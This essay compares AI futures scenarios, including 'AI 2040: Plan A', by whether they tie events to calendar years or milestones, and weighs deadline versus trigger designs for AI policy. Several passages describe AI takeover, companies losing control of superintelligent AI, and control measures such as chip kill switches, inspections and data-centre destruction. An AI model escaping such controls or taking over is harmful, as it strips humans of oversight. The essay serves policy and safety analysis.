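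A writer who dates a milestone late also has to explain the delay. AI was already unusually good at coding in 2025, so Dean called his chapter on early 2030 "Where are the Superhuman Coders?" He answered that companies couldn't find a cheap way to give AI feedback on long, complicated tasks. A writer whose scenario begins with a superhuman coder can skip this question.

In that chapter, AI makes AI research 40% faster, but Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up of about 70% at Anthropic in autumn 2026, more than three years before the chapter is set. Dean did better on revenue, predicting that the four leading American AI companies would together approach $100 billion a year in the first half of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed that figure by July.

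After the superhuman coder arrives, the story splits according to the speed of the takeoff. In the fast branch, the chapters shorten to cover one month each, and an American company goes from a superhuman coder in January 2033 to superintelligence by the end of the summer. China has spies in the American companies but too little time to repeat those companies' training runs. The American company wins the race and then loses control of its AI.

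The slow branch lasts until 2035. China uses robots to build chip factories, overtakes the West in chip production in early 2034, reaches superintelligence first, and keeps control of its AI. Dean stressed that he doesn't think China is inherently better at preventing an AI takeover. He gave the two countries different endings because he thought a slow takeoff would favour the country that could build more and leave more time for existing safety methods to mature.

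China's victory depends on a timetable for chipmaking. Dean assumed that China would at first develop the necessary machines twice as fast as the Dutch company ASML had, and would be mass-producing chips with the most advanced of them by early 2031. After speaking to experts, he thought this was too fast, and put it at about the 30th percentile of his forecast instead of the 50th. If China needs several more years, a different country might win the same takeoff in 2033. A scenario that dates events only from the arrival of a superhuman coder has to leave open which country wins, because that depends partly on the calendar year.

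The title of AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer's February 2025 story, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, gives no year or milestone, so readers can count from whenever they find it. Someone who saw the title on publication would have thought of February 2027, while someone who sees it now might think of December 2028. The title can't go out of date, but it will sound just as urgent in 2035, even if AI has stopped improving by then. A count from a milestone would start only once the milestone was reached.

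### A year to aim for

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence would arrive by default in 2030, an outcome the AI Futures Project wants to prevent. Governments in the story do not allow it until 2040.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team chose 2030 because it was uncertain about timelines and, having already written a story set in 2027, wanted a different default year. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, had a median forecast of 2030, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence sooner.

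In the story, AI dominates the presidential election of 2028. The candidates debate five options:

- Plan D: race to superintelligence as fast as possible.
- Plan C: slow down by a few months, but stay ahead of China.
- Plan B: slow down and also sabotage China's AI programme.
- Plan A: agree with China on a slowdown that each country can verify.
- Plan S: shut down AI development.

The scenario leaves open who wins the election and has the winner carry out the chosen plan. This keeps it neutral between the parties while still placing the decision in a particular year.

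Under Plan A, the two countries make their deal in 2029 and stop new AI training for about six months while they set up inspections. Progress then resumes cautiously. In the mid-2030s they hold AI at the level of top human experts and use it to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. In 2040, once they are confident they have solved alignment, they hand some government powers to AI, and superintelligence follows.

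A scenario with a ten-year delay also has to describe those ten years. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a government dividend supports everyone else. Critics can dispute these details even if they accept the delay. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, thought the economic argument wasn't great even if one accepts the technological one.

### Why 2040?

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the countries need a delay long enough to solve alignment, but that several risks grow if they wait too long.

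The deal might collapse. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, after Russia's war in Ukraine had disrupted it, and Alexander thought the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had barely lasted two years. China might also hide chips. By one estimate, inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat. Better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI cheaper to train, until a university laboratory could train it. Alexander added that the world would still face the threats of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, without superintelligence to help. He concluded that the delay should last decades at most.

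These arguments support a delay of roughly a decade or two, but they don't favor 2040 in particular. Alexander wrote that the scenario has superintelligence follow soon after the handover only for "narrative flow". He thought people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems of 2040 advised it. Under Plan A, the countries can extend their pause indefinitely if they haven't solved alignment.

The story's events are tied to calendar dates, but most of the plan's steps are tied to milestones. Without its dates, the plan is to stop before AI starts rapidly improving itself, set up inspections, hold AI at the level of top experts, and go further only after solving alignment. A government could follow those steps whether they took eight years or thirty.

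The 2040 date is part of a recommendation, so a grader can't treat it as a forecast. The recommendation may still have been good if governments ignore it and superintelligence arrives in 2031, and governments that adopt it may have followed it well even if they wait until 2055. The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at only 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe.

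Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that readers should treat everything in the story except the main recommendations as a prediction of what would follow from them, though he admitted that the authors could have made this clearer. For example, foreigners receive a smaller dividend than Americans. The authors would prefer equal payments in the long run, but they thought the United States would realistically pay foreigners less. A grader could check that detail only if a government first adopted the plan.

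### A deal that may come too late

A more immediate problem is that the deal may come too late. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The story's deal comes in 2029, so by his estimate there was about an even chance that the negotiators would be trying to prevent something that had already begun. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which could be two years before the deal.

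Kokotajlo now wishes the team had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. He thinks this is more plausible, and it would also protect against a breakthrough during the talks. The team could keep the deal's terms and would only need to stop making important regulation wait for the next president.

Other critics objected to the length of the delay. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a member of the team that built the website preferred to restrict the chip supply and let algorithms improve, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Kokotajlo called this one of about five plans that could compete with the published one. Another commenter wanted to ban the creation of new models. People who disagree about how hard alignment is will choose different target years, even if they agree on when superintelligence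 would arrive by default.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who advised the team, wanted a slower handover. He also recommended removing the dates for events after the deal, because the speed of alignment research and voters' choices are too hard to predict. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replied that nobody can tell such a story properly without dates, and that critics would have mocked an undated version.

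Ngo's suggestion suits the plan better because the plan's later steps depend on conditions. But Mowshowitz has a point about the story. Without years, readers couldn't tell whether the treaty has to survive two presidents or six, or how much computing power would accumulate in the meantime. The plan could have kept the years and given a range for each later step, such as a handover between 2036 and 2060.

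### Deadlines and triggers

A law or company policy can also use either clock. It can take effect on a set date (a deadline) or after a specified event (a trigger), such as an AI system reaching a certain capability.

The European Union's AI Act originally required companies with high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to meet most of their obligations from 2 August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed to follow weren't ready in time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed starting these obligations only once the standards or other support were available, with final deadlines in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The original date was too early for the people writing the standards, though it could also have been too late if dangerous systems had appeared in 2025.

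In 2025, one trigger in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it hadn't determined whether the model could do this, but it applied the safeguards anyway because it couldn't rule the possibility out. If the policy had required proof first, the model would have had weaker safeguards while the company ran more tests. Applying safeguards before the question is settled avoids that delay, but it will sometimes burden a harmless model with restrictions it doesn't need.

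The trigger in Plan A has much larger consequences. If the United States or China breaks the deal, the other can destroy the data centres built since the deal began. To make this easier, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, and China builds its own in Canada. Each also gives the other access to switches that can disable the chips. These measures are meant to return the world to roughly the computing power it had in 2029 if the deal collapses.

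Without this trigger, the delay could make a later takeoff far more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compared the growing stock of chips to dry wood piling up in a city with a fire outside its gates. He calculated from Plan A's figures that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He also used Plan A's estimate that a tenfold increase in computing power makes a takeoff five times as fast, though Kokotajlo's own guess was about three times. The table shows how each estimate would change a takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030.

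| Deal collapses in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of takeoff (five times as fast per tenfold increase) | Length of takeoff (three times as fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4½ days |

These estimates extrapolate far from a rough rule, and a takeoff might run into limits that more chips can't remove. But even in the slower version, a government in 2040 would have less than a week to respond.

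Davidson described three things that have to go right. China would have to detect American cheating quickly, although the cheaters could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the inspections. It would then have to destroy the data centres before American troops could arrive to defend them. Finally, its leaders would have to choose to do this even though they would lose their own data centres in return, and probably most of their robots and factories too, since otherwise either side could quickly rebuild.

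Davidson worried most about this choice. A leader who doubted that a takeoff was dangerous might hesitate for several days, and the takeoff could be over by then. To avoid this delay, Davidson suggested letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy before anyone checked it.

Davidson leaned towards restricting new chips at first and letting software improve slowly. Countries could add chips later if they needed them but would find it hard to give up chips they already had. A LessWrong commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* also wanted to focus on chips. The commenter thought that today's kind of AI might eventually set off a takeoff, "but not at a predictable time". A limit on the stock of chips would help in that case because nobody would have to guess the date or notice the first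 sign.

Someone also has to decide when to relax the restrictions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticised Plan A for having no decision procedures, though the plan explains in detail how to make chips visible to both governments. Kokotajlo expects the countries to argue case by case at first about what is safe, and hopes a more formal process will develop. Until then, the two governments could agree to wait for alignment to be solved but disagree about whether it has been solved.

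### Leaving enough time to act

A trigger is useful only if the response can be completed before the danger arrives. Kokotajlo estimated that a crash programme to build closely monitored data centres would take six to eighteen months. Suppose a government waits for a superhuman coder, takes two months to confirm that one exists, and needs another twelve to build the data centres. If the takeoff from superhuman coder to superintelligence lasts ten months, the data centres will be ready four months after superintelligence arrives.

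A government could set the trigger earlier, at some weaker capability that usually comes a year or more before a superhuman coder. It could also have monitoring equipment ready in advance. Kokotajlo estimated that developing and making the first of this equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars. Officials would then only have to confirm the milestone and start using it. Without the equipment, they could still send inspectors to check that the chips are switched off, but switching them off would also cut off every customer who relies on them.

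A calendar deadline works well for preparation because officials can start now and know how long most of the work takes. Restrictions are easier to justify once the danger is close, so they are better tied to a milestone. For example, a government could require monitoring equipment in every new data centre by the end of 2027, but limit AI research only after an outside evaluator finds that a company is close to automating it.

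Mowshowitz has proposed that a plan should work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027. Monitoring equipment meets this test if companies can install it soon, since the equipment would be just as useful in 2031. Legal protection for employees who report dangerous practices also meets it.

Work on the next presidential election is less useful if takeoff comes early. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that much of the probability of a takeoff falls in the presidential term from 2029 to 2033. It also argues that all the candidates will sound cautious about AI by the general election, so voters will make the real choice in the primaries, and campaigners should find or persuade good candidates by the end of 2027. This is sensible advice for a takeoff in 2030, but if takeoff comes in 2027, the current president will make the important decisions, and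 campaigners would also need to persuade the people already in office.

A plan written only for 2027 can also fail if takeoff comes later. Emergency limits on AI research that Congress set to expire at the end of 2028 would give no protection against a takeoff in 2029. Congress could instead require a new vote every two years and keep the limits until an independent evaluator found that companies could control the AI they were building.
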